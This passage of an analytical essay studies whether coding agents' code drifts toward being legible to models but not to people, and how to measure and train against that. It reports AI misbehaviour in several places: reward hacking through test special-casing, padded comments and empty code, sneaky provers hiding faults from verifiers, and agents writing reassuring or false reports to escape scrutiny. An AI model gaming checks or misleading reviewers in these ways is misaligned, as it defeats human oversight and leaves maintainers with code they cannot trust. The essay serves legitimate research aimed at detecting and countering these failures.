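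Bug repair is a more practical test. Oertel and colleagues created bugs by making small changes to working programs, such as shifting a number by one, reversing a condition or turning a plus into a minus. These changes fit almost any program, so researchers could plant similar bugs in code written by each agent version. Oertel and colleagues only asked participants to mark the bugs, but asking people to fix them would be stricter because tests could check each repair.

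Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, gave newcomers a larger task. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professionals. The second group's completion times and code quality did not differ significantly between the two kinds of solution. The data come from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and no model attempted the same work. The experiment is therefore a good template for measuring *H*, but it cannot show how *G* has changed.

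Review time is easy to collect from project records but hard to interpret. A reviewer may approve a change within a minute because it is clear or because she didn't read it, and a long queue can delay even a simple change. Review time would be easier to interpret in an experiment where reviewers had to find planted faults before approving.

Ratings are also easy to collect, but people disagree about what is readable. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, analysed 124 Java snippets that nine students had each rated from 1 to 5. Agreement among the students was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) also found that people did not agree consistently, even when the study drew their attention to specific aspects of the code.

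Averaging many ratings reduces this noise, but it does not correct the error if people misjudge their own understanding in the same direction. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, such as `fee <= 1000`. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases.

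Some assertions came with an explanation in English. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones. Yet those who saw poor explanations were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). Agents write a lot of fluent explanation, so a study that relied only on people's own ratings of how well they understood agents' code could easily overestimate *H*.

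### Tests for models

A model can take the same tests as people, in a fresh session with no record of how the agent wrote the code. But strong agents may pass nearly all of them. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, cleaner code barely affected Claude Code's success rate but reduced its reasoning text by 11.1%. Token counts can show extra effort that success rates don't, but they vary so much between runs that each task needs many repetitions.

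Researchers could combine success and effort in one measure by giving the model a token limit. If obscure code takes more tokens to work with, the model will reach the limit more often and complete fewer tasks. *M*, like *H*, would then be the share of tasks completed correctly within a fixed limit.

Surprisal needs no tasks at all. It measures how unexpected each token is to a language model, given the tokens before it:

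```
s_i = −log₂ p(t_i | all earlier tokens)
```

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to token *t_i*. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

But models can use text that they find hard to predict, as Zhu and colleagues showed with compressed passages. Simple averages of surprisal have further problems, according to *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026). The opening tokens of a snippet have high surprisal because little comes before them, and a rare constant can raise the average without confusing anyone. Predictable code can also be hard to reason about.

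Comments also distort the average. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) strips all comments before measuring surprisal, because English sentences raise surprisal and would make well-documented code look worse. The score therefore cannot reflect whether the comments help.

Surprisal may also indicate how hard code is for people to understand. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people answered more slowly and less accurately when code was harder for a model to predict. However, a study cannot use the same surprisal score for both *H* and *M*, because the two brackets in the formula would always be equal and *G* would stay at zero regardless of how well people could read the code.

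### BTTF, an automatic readability score

Testing legibility on people is slow, so a reliable automatic estimate of it would be useful. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) introduced one called BTTF, which combines 11 measurements of a piece of code.

| Measurement | What raises it | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator density | Many operations per line | Text |
| Decision density | Many comparisons per line | Text |
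| Expression–literal density | Many compound expressions relative to plain values | Text |
| Longest line length | One very long line | Text |
| Computation-and-control pattern count | Many different kinds of calculation, assignment and branching | Embeddings |
| Identifier embedding dispersion | Names with unrelated meanings | Embeddings |
| Literal-tail surprisal | Very unexpected constants | Surprisal |
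| Identifier-onset surprisal | Names that begin unexpectedly | Surprisal |
| Assignment-value surprisal | Unexpected values given to variables | Surprisal |
| Declaration-surprisal variation | A mixture of conventional and unusual declarations | Surprisal |
| Short-identifier context dependence | Short names that depend on code much further up | Surprisal |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that related pieces get similar numbers. BTTF uses embeddings to estimate whether the parts of a program form a few familiar groups or many unrelated ones.

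For most of the surprisal measurements, BTTF divides the bits by the length of the text in bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte. Suppose a model gives the name `fee` a probability of 1 in 4 at some point in the late-fee function, and the name `q` a probability of 1 in 256. These probabilities are invented, but they show the calculation:

```
fee: 2 bits / 3 bytes ≈ 0.67 bits per byte
q:   8 bits / 1 byte  = 8 bits per byte
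```

Dividing by bytes makes results from different models easier to compare, because models split the same name into different numbers of tokens. Measuring particular parts of the code also avoids some of the problems with a single average.

BTTF multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Wang and Barr fitted the weights to 1,100 samples of code that people had rated, 1,083 of them from five public datasets and 17 from a set they made themselves. All 11 weights were negative in each of the 15 combinations of language models and embedding models they tried, so a higher value on any measurement lowers the readability score.

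Spearman's correlation measured how closely the score's rankings matched human ratings. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. BTTF's correlation averaged 0.631 when it learned from part of every dataset and ranked the remaining samples, and 0.638 when it learned from five datasets and ranked the sixth. The best competing method, asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a rating, averaged 0.537.

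BTTF's lead is probably smaller than those averages suggest. The averages weight each dataset equally, and BTTF did best by far on the 17 programs, which a model wrote after being told to make some clear and others confusing. Without them, BTTF's two averages both fall to about 0.59, and the closest competitor, a 2011 formula with only three measurements, scores 0.53. Wang and Barr also used all six datasets to choose BTTF's 11 measurements, so none of them is a fully independent test of BTTF.

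A second test used 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects. Wang and Barr made 13 kinds of change that should reduce readability, each applied separately to the original code:

- They removed comments, and replaced names with shortened, misleading or garbled ones.
- They rewrote numbers in hexadecimal (a base-16 notation), and reversed conditions.
- They added branches that never run, readable but unrelated code, and unreadable unrelated code.
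- They removed about 40% of the line breaks.
- They split numbers into sums of two variables, removed helpful intermediate variables, and replaced `for` loops with more awkward `while` loops.

The table shows how often BTTF and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the changed version a lower score than the original.

| Type of change | BTTF, Java | GPT-6.1, Java | BTTF, Python | GPT-6.1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
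| Comments | 94.4% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| Names | 90.8% | 99.0% | 80.5% | 95.1% |
| Expressions | 92.0% | 75.0% | 93.5% | 82.6% |
| Added code | 98.4% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Layout | 99.0% | 100.0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Intermediate variables | 82.2% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 83.9% |
| Loops | 81.0% | 95.2% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| All changes | 93.8% | 95.5% | 87.6% | 92.7% |

The response to layout is especially relevant because layout is where helping people and helping models conflict most clearly. But the test includes only changes that should lower the score, so it does not show how often BTTF would mark down a harmless change. It also counts even a tiny drop in the score as a success.

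BTTF's strong response to missing comments is misleading because none of its 11 measurements covers the content of comments. Deleting a line that holds only a comment raises the number of operations per line because fewer lines remain. Adding a useless comment on its own line lowers that number and can improve the score.

The readable version of the late-fee function and the one with the comment "option B, as agreed" have the same code, names and number of lines. BTTF could distinguish them only by a slightly longer line and any effect the comments had on how predictable the code was. It would therefore be a poor test of the missing context that people complain about in agents' comments.

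The rated samples are also mostly Java, and nearly all come from datasets created between 2009 and 2024. BTTF could help researchers choose which changes to study and suggest why people find them hard to understand, but it would need testing against how well people actually understand code written by recent agents.

### Models as judges of readability

Asking a model to rate readability is simpler than building a score like BTTF, and it works in any language the model knows. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 code snippets that people had rated. Ten models produced more than 1.4 million ratings under different prompts and settings.

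The models rated 65.0% of the snippets readable, compared with 43.7% for people, who chose a neutral rating more often. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was only 0.25 in Java, and almost zero in Python (0.02) and CUDA (0.00), a language for programming graphics chips. An older formula's scores matched people's ratings in Java slightly better, with a correlation of 0.31.

Listing criteria that developers consider important in the prompt changed the judge's explanations more than its scores. The share of explanations for ordinary Java code that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%, but the average error across all the code stayed about the same (0.98 points before and 1.00 after, on a five-point scale). A judge's explanations can evidently mention the right criteria more often without its ratings getting closer to people's.

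Those models are old, but newer ones have not solved the problem. He and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rate the 124 Java snippets, then compared each model's ratings with the median of the students' ratings. As a human baseline, they compared each student's ratings with the median of the other eight. Agreement was between 0.17 and 0.19 for the models and 0.40 for the students. Two systems that combined several judgements from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.52 and 0.46, but neither was consistently better than single models at judging code summaries and change descriptions.

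GPT-6.1 Sol looks stronger in Wang and Barr's tests, partly because they measured only whether it put snippets in the right order. Krippendorff's alpha also penalises a judge that rates everything highly. Even GPT-6.1 Sol had a correlation of only 0.21 on one dataset. One snippet in that dataset contained just three statements, including a long chain of calls with unexplained numbers, and people rated it 2.6 out of 5. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed most of these faults but still gave it 18 out of 20.

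A judge that is equally generous to all code would do little harm in a drift study, because the generosity would cancel out. The danger is a judge that favours agents' code. If *b_a* and *b_h* are the amounts by which a judge overestimates *H* for agent-written and human-written code, then:

```
measured G = true G + (b_a − b_h)
```

Suppose that in the invented example, the judge is fair in year one but favours agents' code by 8 points in year two. The measured *G* then falls from −2 to −3 instead of to −11, so the study detects only 1 point of the 9-point drift.

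*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, warns that a judge may favour code from its own model family because the style is similar. The audit also tests judges on two identical pieces of code, one of which comes with a long note justifying it. Agents often supply such notes, so a judge in a drift study should see the code with and without them.

Researchers can measure a judge's bias if they have an independent standard. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) does this for correctness by subtracting the share of programs that pass their tests from the share that the judge calls correct. If a judge approves 80 of 100 programs and only 70 pass, its bias is +0.10. No test suite can measure legibility, so researchers would have to test how well people understand a sample of the code from each agent version, since a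 bias estimate from older agents may not apply to newer ones.

Judges that compare two pieces of code are also influenced by the order in which they see them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports gaps of 8% to 24% between the overall accuracy of general-purpose models and their accuracy when order was taken into account. The gaps were 10% to 45% for models trained specifically as judges. Showing every pair in both orders reduces this problem but does not correct for a preference for a familiar style.

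### Other effects that could mislead

Even a perfect test of understanding could give the wrong answer if newer agents receive harder work. Suppose people score 85% on agents' code for easy tasks and 65% for hard ones, while a model scores 93% and 91%. If agents move from 80% easy tasks to 80% hard ones, people's average falls from 81% to 69%, while the model's falls only from 92.6% to 91.4%. If the human-written comparison code stays the same, *G* falls by almost 11 points, although the agents' style has not changed.

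The human-written code can change too, because programmers today may use agents without saying so. This would make human and agent code more alike and could hide a real difference. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using human code from before 2022. Another option is to pay programmers to do the study's tasks under supervision, without AI.

Readers may adapt to agents' code, as regular users have adapted to Claudish. If participants in later years have spent more time reading agents' work, *H_a* may hold steady while the code becomes harder for newcomers. Borg and colleagues suggest that their experiment may be one of the last with a large group of developers not yet fundamentally affected by AI assistants. Later studies will have to record how much participants use agents and compare light users with heavy ones.

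Language models may adapt in a similar way. As agents write more of the public code that new models train on, those models may assign higher probabilities to the agents' habits. The same obscure code would then have lower surprisal, and a score like BTTF might rate it as more readable even though people found it just as hard to read. This is an inference that these studies did not test, but it is plausible because Improta and colleagues found that code from different language models shares a recognisable style.

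The same familiarity could make new models better at working with agents' code. This is another reason to keep an older model as the fixed reader. Researchers could also test a current model and report its results separately, since a company will care about the models it uses.

### A study that would settle the question

The strongest design would collect code from successive agent versions and test it all at the same time. Every version would do the same programming tasks with the same tools and instructions, and the instructions would not mention style or the intended reader. The tasks would have to be private, so that none could have appeared in any model's training data. Half might start from an empty repository and half from an existing project, to show whether any oddities in the agents' code came from the surrounding code.

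Programmers working without AI would write the human code by doing the same tasks. The researchers would save each finished solution with its comments and change description, but remove anything that identified the author. They should keep the original formatting because it affects legibility.

Newer agents will solve more tasks, and code that fails its tests could be confusing merely because it is wrong. The main comparison should therefore include only tasks that every version solved. This leaves mostly easier tasks, so a separate comparison among the newer versions could cover the harder ones.

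The human readers should be programmers who have never seen the projects. Each would receive randomly assigned solutions, never two to the same task, and would not know who had written them. For each solution, they would explain its purpose, fix a planted bug and extend the code slightly, without AI and within a time limit. Hidden tests would check the code, and graders who did not know who had written the original solution would check the explanations.

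Models would do the same work in fresh sessions with a token limit. At least two should come from different companies, in case a model works best with code written by its own model family. Open models would be preferable because researchers can keep using the same version for years. Pilot runs would help set the token limit so that the models pass some tasks and fail others.

Testing all the code together also makes the calculation simpler. The scores for human-written code are the same in both gaps, so they cancel out when one *G* is subtracted from the other:

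```
change in G = (H_new − H_old) − (M_new − M_old)
```

The human-written code is still worth including, because it shows whether agents' code is better or worse than the human standard.

The study would need many human answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *H* from 78% to 70%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of answers for each version is roughly:

```
n = 7.84 × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.08² ≈ 470
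```

Testing five agent versions and the human-written code would require about 2,800 answers, or 470 hours of programmers' time at ten minutes each. The real number would be higher because answers from the same person or about the same task tend to be alike. Detecting a smaller change would take far more answers. Model runs can be repeated until they add little uncertainty.

If people did worse on the newer versions' code while the fixed models did as well or better, that would be strong evidence of drift. It would also suggest a learned tendency, because no one had asked for code that suited models.

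Researchers can recruit the readers later, but they have to collect the code before companies retire the models behind the older agents. A study that starts after that can use only the code somebody saved.

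## Training signals that reward human-legible work

Developers might train against drift because they have found it or because they want to prevent it. Tests alone can't do this, because readable and obscure code can both pass them. But developers are unlikely to stop using tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing every test a standard recipe for training software agents. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing bugs in repositories, supported by other signals. A reward for legibility would therefore have to work alongside the tests.

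### Adding legibility to a test reward

Let *L* be a legibility score from 0 to 1, and let λ set how much that score counts:

```
reward = pass × (1 + λL)
```

Here *pass* is the usual test reward of 1 or 0. Suppose an agent can write in two styles. Style A is terse, passes 90% of the time and has an *L* of 0.3. Style B is clearer, passes 85% of the time and has an *L* of 0.8. Their average rewards are:

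```
A: 0.90 × (1 + 0.3λ) = 0.90 + 0.27λ
B: 0.85 × (1 + 0.8λ) = 0.85 + 0.68λ
```

When λ is 0, A scores 0.05 higher than B. Raising λ helps B more than A, and B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.05/0.41, or about 0.12. Training then favours the clearer style, even though it fails five more times in every hundred attempts. That may be a good trade, because a failed test means another attempt, while obscure code that passes slows down every later reader.

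A large λ can make the trade much worse. A perfectly legible style that passed only 70% of the time would beat B once λ exceeded 7.5.

Multiplying the two terms also prevents code that fails its tests from earning a reward for being easy to read, which could happen if the developer added λ*L* to the test result instead. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a model that learned to write empty code or nothing but comments when its reward measured quality alone. Under the formula above, an empty program earns nothing because it fails the tests. But the formula does not protect against code that passes the tests by cheating. The same review cites a benchmark designed to catch models that write special cases for particular tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Such code could be perfectly readable and earn the full reward.

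Errors in measuring *L* can also change which style wins. The table shows what happens if the scorer overrates the terse style but scores the clear one correctly.

| Measured *L* for style A | λ above which B wins |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.76 | B never wins |

In the last row, the scorer still rates B as more legible, but by too little to make up for B's lower pass rate. By contrast, overrating both styles by 0.2 only raises the threshold from 0.122 to 0.125. Random errors slow learning but mostly average out over many attempts. Errors that consistently favour one style are more dangerous because training will make that style more common.

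### Static checkers

The easiest way to measure *L* is with a rule checker such as Pylint. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided Pylint's score by ten and used the result as a reward. They trained four small models on 1,438 hard programming problems and compared this reward with four others, including the share of tests passed. The table shows the percentage of problems each trained model solved on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python tasks.

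| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 67.7 | 59.1 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 |

Three of the four models improved with the Pylint reward, even though Pylint never ran their code. One likely reason is that Pylint reports outright errors, such as undefined names, as well as poor style. The differences are small, since three points on HumanEval is only five problems. Training with Pylint was also faster, because running the tests roughly doubled training time for two of the models.

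However, Ouyang and colleagues measured only whether the code worked, and they acknowledge that the rewards might rank differently on readability or maintainability. Their experiment suggests that a style reward need not make a model much worse at programming, but it does not show that the models' code became easier to read.

Pylint's formula gives a reason to doubt that rewarding a higher Pylint score would make agents' code easier for people to read. The score depends on the number of problems reported per statement, and Pylint reports only once that a function has too many branches, however many more the agent adds. Suppose Pylint reports three problems in a function of 60 statements, all about its size and structure. The function scores 9.5 out of 10. If the agent lets it grow to 240 statements without breaking any other rule, the score rises to almost 9.9. This could partly explain why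 most models in *SWE-CI* scored higher than human developers on Pylint but lower on the maintainability index. Pylint also reports missing docstrings, but a docstring that merely repeats the function's name satisfies that check.

An experiment in *Beyond Passing Tests* comes closer to measuring the effect on readers. The paper trained two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4 with a reward for code that passed its tests and drew no warnings from static checkers. The table shows results for the 31-billion-parameter version. "Best of four" means generating four attempts and keeping the one that did best on the visible tests and the checkers. In the "repair loop", the original model revised its code in response to the checkers' warnings, using up to four calls.

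| Method | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Model judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Original model, repair loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Original model, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Trained model, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

Training removed a third of the warnings that remained with best-of-four sampling, but the judge's score hardly changed. The repair loop removed more warnings, but the judge rated its code lower than the best-of-four code. People who rated a sample of the code found no clear difference between best-of-four sampling and any other method.

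Yet code with fewer warnings generally got better human ratings, with a correlation of −0.81 between the number of warnings and one person's ratings across 440 pieces of code. A checker can evidently be a good guide to the readability of code that nobody has optimised for it and still be a poor target for training, because a model can remove the warnings without making the code easier to read. The review also cites a study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied CodeQL, another checker.

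### Readability scores and model judges

A readability score like BTTF would be harder to satisfy than a list of style rules. But its measurements are fixed, so training would still favour the easiest way to improve the score, such as adding useless comments on their own lines.

A model judge can assess things no formula covers, such as whether a name fits its purpose or a comment explains a reason. Developers usually give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each grade. The judge in *Beyond Passing Tests*, Claude Opus 5.5, used a rubric and corrected for length. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with the average ratings of two people, whose own ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other. Earlier studies of readability judges found much weaker agreement. However, the two raters were the paper's author and a colleague, and both rated the code without having to repair or extend it.

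Good agreement before training may not last either. The review cites chatbot research in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. Model judges also tend to favour longer text. A coding agent trained with a judge that isn't corrected for this bias might therefore learn to pad its comments and reports. Anthropic's judges appear to have rewarded a model in a similar way for advertising its own good conduct.

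A developer can't detect this by using the same judge to measure whether the agent has improved. One project in the review made roughly this mistake by measuring progress with the GPT-3.5 judge that had labelled its training data. A judge from another company would be a better check, and a test with human readers would be better still.

### A weaker reader who has to check the work

Instead of asking a judge for its opinion, a developer can reward work that lets a weaker reader tell right from wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prompt told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round of training had three steps:

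1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practised both roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that did so.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round with fresh copies of both models.

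Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn tricks that make the verifier accept anything. The sneaky role exposes the verifier to those tricks in the next round, so it learns to reject them.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on. This is direct evidence that rewarding correctness alone can make work harder for people to check. The experiment used mathematics, not code, and it would be evidence of drift toward work legible mainly to AI only if other models could still follow the solutions easily.

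In the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they judged the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

Training for legibility lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) summarises the results as about 60% of problems solved, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. In the λ example, the loss was only five points.

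The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked with verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and legibility was poor. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was again poor. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. Still, the result suggests that a judge as capable as the agent may be a poor choice for training legible writing, because the agent can satisfy it with writing that only a capable reader can follow.

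Very small verifiers were also easier to fool. The researchers attacked the verifiers with provers trained only to deceive them. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round, while those a hundredth of its size resisted every attack after the first round.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried the game on code. In principle, a helpful agent would write the correct late-fee function, and a sneaky one would write a version that waives the fee for books exactly 13 days late. The weaker model would decide which was correct by reading the code without running it, and hidden tests would supply the true answer. The drawback is that the developer would be training an agent to hide faults in software. Kirchner and colleagues used one model for both roles, but a company would have good reason to keep the sneaky agent separate from the one it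 planned to release.

### Judges that see only the finished work

If agents write obscure comments because their judges have read the whole working session, a simple remedy is to hide the session. The judge would see only the task, the repository and the finished work, as a later maintainer would. Without the session, a comment like "option B, as agreed" would be unclear, so the agent would score higher by explaining the choice or deleting the comment.

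A strong judge might still be too forgiving, because it can guess what unclear phrases mean. When the user who complained about the "3-submission backtest budget" listed that phrase with two others, another reader proposed plausible meanings for all three. A judge could do the same and mark the phrases as clear, although its guesses might be wrong. It would be safer to have the judge write down what each phrase means, then compare its answers with the record of the session.

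That comparison also helps with a second problem. A judge who hasn't seen the session can tell whether a comment is clear, but often not whether it is true. "The library's rules cap every fee at 1000 cents" is just as clear if the agent invented the rule. The developer therefore needs a separate check for truth, by a judge or a person with access to the facts, and should reward a comment only if it passes both checks.

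The agent could still exploit this arrangement by repeating the background in every comment so that no reader lacks context. A length limit would discourage that, but it might lead the agent to compress its sentences, and the judge would have little trouble reading the compressed version. Hiding the session should therefore reduce undefined labels and missing context, but it is unlikely to prevent dense prose.

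There seems to be no direct evidence yet on how well this works. A fairly simple experiment could provide some. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one copy's judge sees the sessions, and then give both copies' work to programmers new to the project.

### Evidence from maintainers

The most relevant evidence would come from people who have to work with the code. Wang and colleagues argue that research on coding agents has largely left them out by focusing on tasks that agents complete alone. They point out that everyday use already produces plenty of evidence. Users of the code editor Cursor, for instance, accepted or rejected its suggestions more than 400 million times a day, and its makers learned from these decisions that the timing of a suggestion mattered as much as its content.

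A developer can accept a suggestion in a moment, and acceptance is weak evidence that anyone will understand the code next year. The edits a reviewer makes before merging a change are better evidence. If she renames `b` to `daysLate` and deletes the phrase "option B, as agreed", training can treat her version as better than the original.

Rewarding the absence of edits would be a mistake, though. A reviewer who doesn't read a change won't edit it either, so an agent rewarded for unedited work would earn the most reward where people paid the least attention. Developers could avoid this by using edits as a training signal and ignoring their absence.

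Review time has a similar problem. An agent could shorten reviews by making small, clear changes or by writing descriptions so reassuring that reviewers don't look closely.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that can separate clear work from work that people merely approve. They define verifiability as how often a person's verdict on an agent's work agrees with the true verdict:

```
verifiability = average agreement between human verdict and true verdict
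```

Suppose 50 of 100 changes contain faults. A reviewer who approves everything is right only half the time, so her quick approvals give the agent little reward. If only five changes were faulty, she would be right 95% of the time. The measure therefore works best with a balanced mixture of good and faulty changes. A company can arrange that mixture in an experiment but would not want so many faults in its real software.

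Having someone new repair the code later is the hardest of these signals to game. A programmer who has never seen the project has to fix a bug or add a feature, and hidden tests check the result. Good names, simple structure and recorded reasons count to the extent that they help the programmer. The agent could prepare for a repair it expected, for example by leaving notes about that one bug, so the repair tasks would have to vary.

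The main difficulty is the human time required. Eight attempts at each of Ouyang and colleagues' training problems would total about 11,500. A person who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need more than 1,900 hours, and training a leading model involves far more attempts. Real repairs may also come months or years after the agent wrote the code, too late to score the attempt.

A more practical approach would be to collect a few thousand results from people, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as *L*. This brings back the risk that the agent learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so the developer would have to keep testing new work on people and correcting the predictor.

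Wang and colleagues answer the objection about cost partly by pointing to measures that software can compute, including the maintainability index. That index would be risky to use as a reward because its basic version scores the one-line late-fee function higher than the readable one.

They also suggest simulating users, with GitHub histories as a guide to how real developers differ in clarity, consistency and expertise. They warn that models told to act like a human tend to be too alike and too cooperative. A simulated maintainer would also have to get confused where a person would, which is even harder. A capable model that can easily parse dense prose may be bad at this, even if its imitation of a maintainer is otherwise convincing.

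### Adjusting or rewriting the work afterwards

Developers can also change an agent's style without retraining it. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, did this by altering a model's internal activity while it ran. They started with pairs of programs that differed in one respect, such as having clear or obscure names. From the differences in the model's activity between the two programs in each pair, they extracted a direction, a list of numbers that represents the change from one kind of code to the other. They then added these directions to the activity:

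```
new activity = old activity + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃
```

The directions *d₁*, *d₂* and *d₃* stand for more comments, better names and simpler branching, and the numbers *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* set their strengths. The researchers required the three directions to be at right angles so that adjusting one would interfere less with the others. A novice could raise *c₁* to get more comments, and an expert could lower it. The method needs only a few dozen examples for each direction, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most leading models don't have.

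At the settings Gao and colleagues chose, correctness fell by 0.28% to 0.95% in three models. They measured correctness with multiple-choice questions in which the model had to pick the correct program, not by testing code it had written. They measured readability mainly with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program had a high density of comments. The adjusted models also became relatively more likely to produce the readable version of a program, but no people read the code.

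In one of the examples, the "high comment density" version of a one-line function has a comment that simply restates the line. Redundant comments were one of the most common faults in model-written code in Ye and colleagues' study, so turning up this setting could make the code worse. No setting can supply information the model doesn't have, such as the reason the library caps its fees.

Choosing among several attempts is simpler and needs no access to the model's internals. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, keeping the best of four attempts raised the judge's score about as much as training and sampling did together. But this method can select a readable version only if the agent writes one.

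A second model could instead rewrite the work. Kim and Lee tried this in mathematics to avoid the legibility tax. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then a translator to restate its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator earned a reward only if it kept the solver's answer. The solver was correct on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The gap between the two methods may be unusually large because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

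Rewriting code is harder than translating a solution, where only the answer has to be preserved, because rewritten code has to behave the same way as the original for every input, and tests cover only some inputs. The rewriter also needs the record of the original agent's session, or it may invent a reason for an unexplained line or keep a misleading name. And if training scores only the rewriter's output for legibility, nothing discourages the original agent from writing more obscure code. The team should therefore store and run the rewritten version, so that people review the program they use.

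### A public test of clear writing

The user who suspects that judges see too much of the session has also proposed a public test of how clearly models write. An independent organisation would run it, so that no company could grade its own models by the principles it had used to train them. The simplest version would add a detailed rubric, perhaps written by skilled authors, to existing tests of technical summarising. Public rankings would give companies a reason to compete, and suppliers of training data could use the test to see what kind of examples to produce. The proposal assumes that agents write badly partly because clear writing is hard to measure.

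One reply warns against using a weak model as the reader, for example by having Claude Fable explain something to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, because weak models misunderstand things in different ways from people who lack context. Experiments on code support this objection. Removing the code's layout barely affected even small models, though it can slow people down a great deal. A weak model's score would therefore give an agent little reason to indent its code. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the tasks that were hard for students only partly overlapped with those that were hard for small models.

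By contrast, Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions their small verifiers could check more easily were also easier for people to check. The difference may come from the material, because people and models follow much the same steps in a short arithmetic solution. A weak model could still be useful as a cheap reader for the test if people regularly attempted the same items and the organisers dropped any on which the model and the people disagreed.

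Another reply is that clear prose can be false. The report "everything works" is easy to understand even when it is untrue, and it would score full marks on a rubric for clarity. Training on such a rubric could make an agent's false reports more convincing. The proposal treats truthfulness as a separate problem and accepts that better communication might also make models more persuasive.

A test could cover both by scoring what readers come to believe. Suppose an agent reports, "Members now get 7 days' grace. Nothing changes for non-members," but has also raised the grace period for non-members from three days to five. A reader asked how many free days a non-member gets will answer three, but running the code will show that the answer is five. The report would lose marks even though it is clear. Developers could train on any public questions, so the organisers would have to keep some tasks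 private and replace them regularly.
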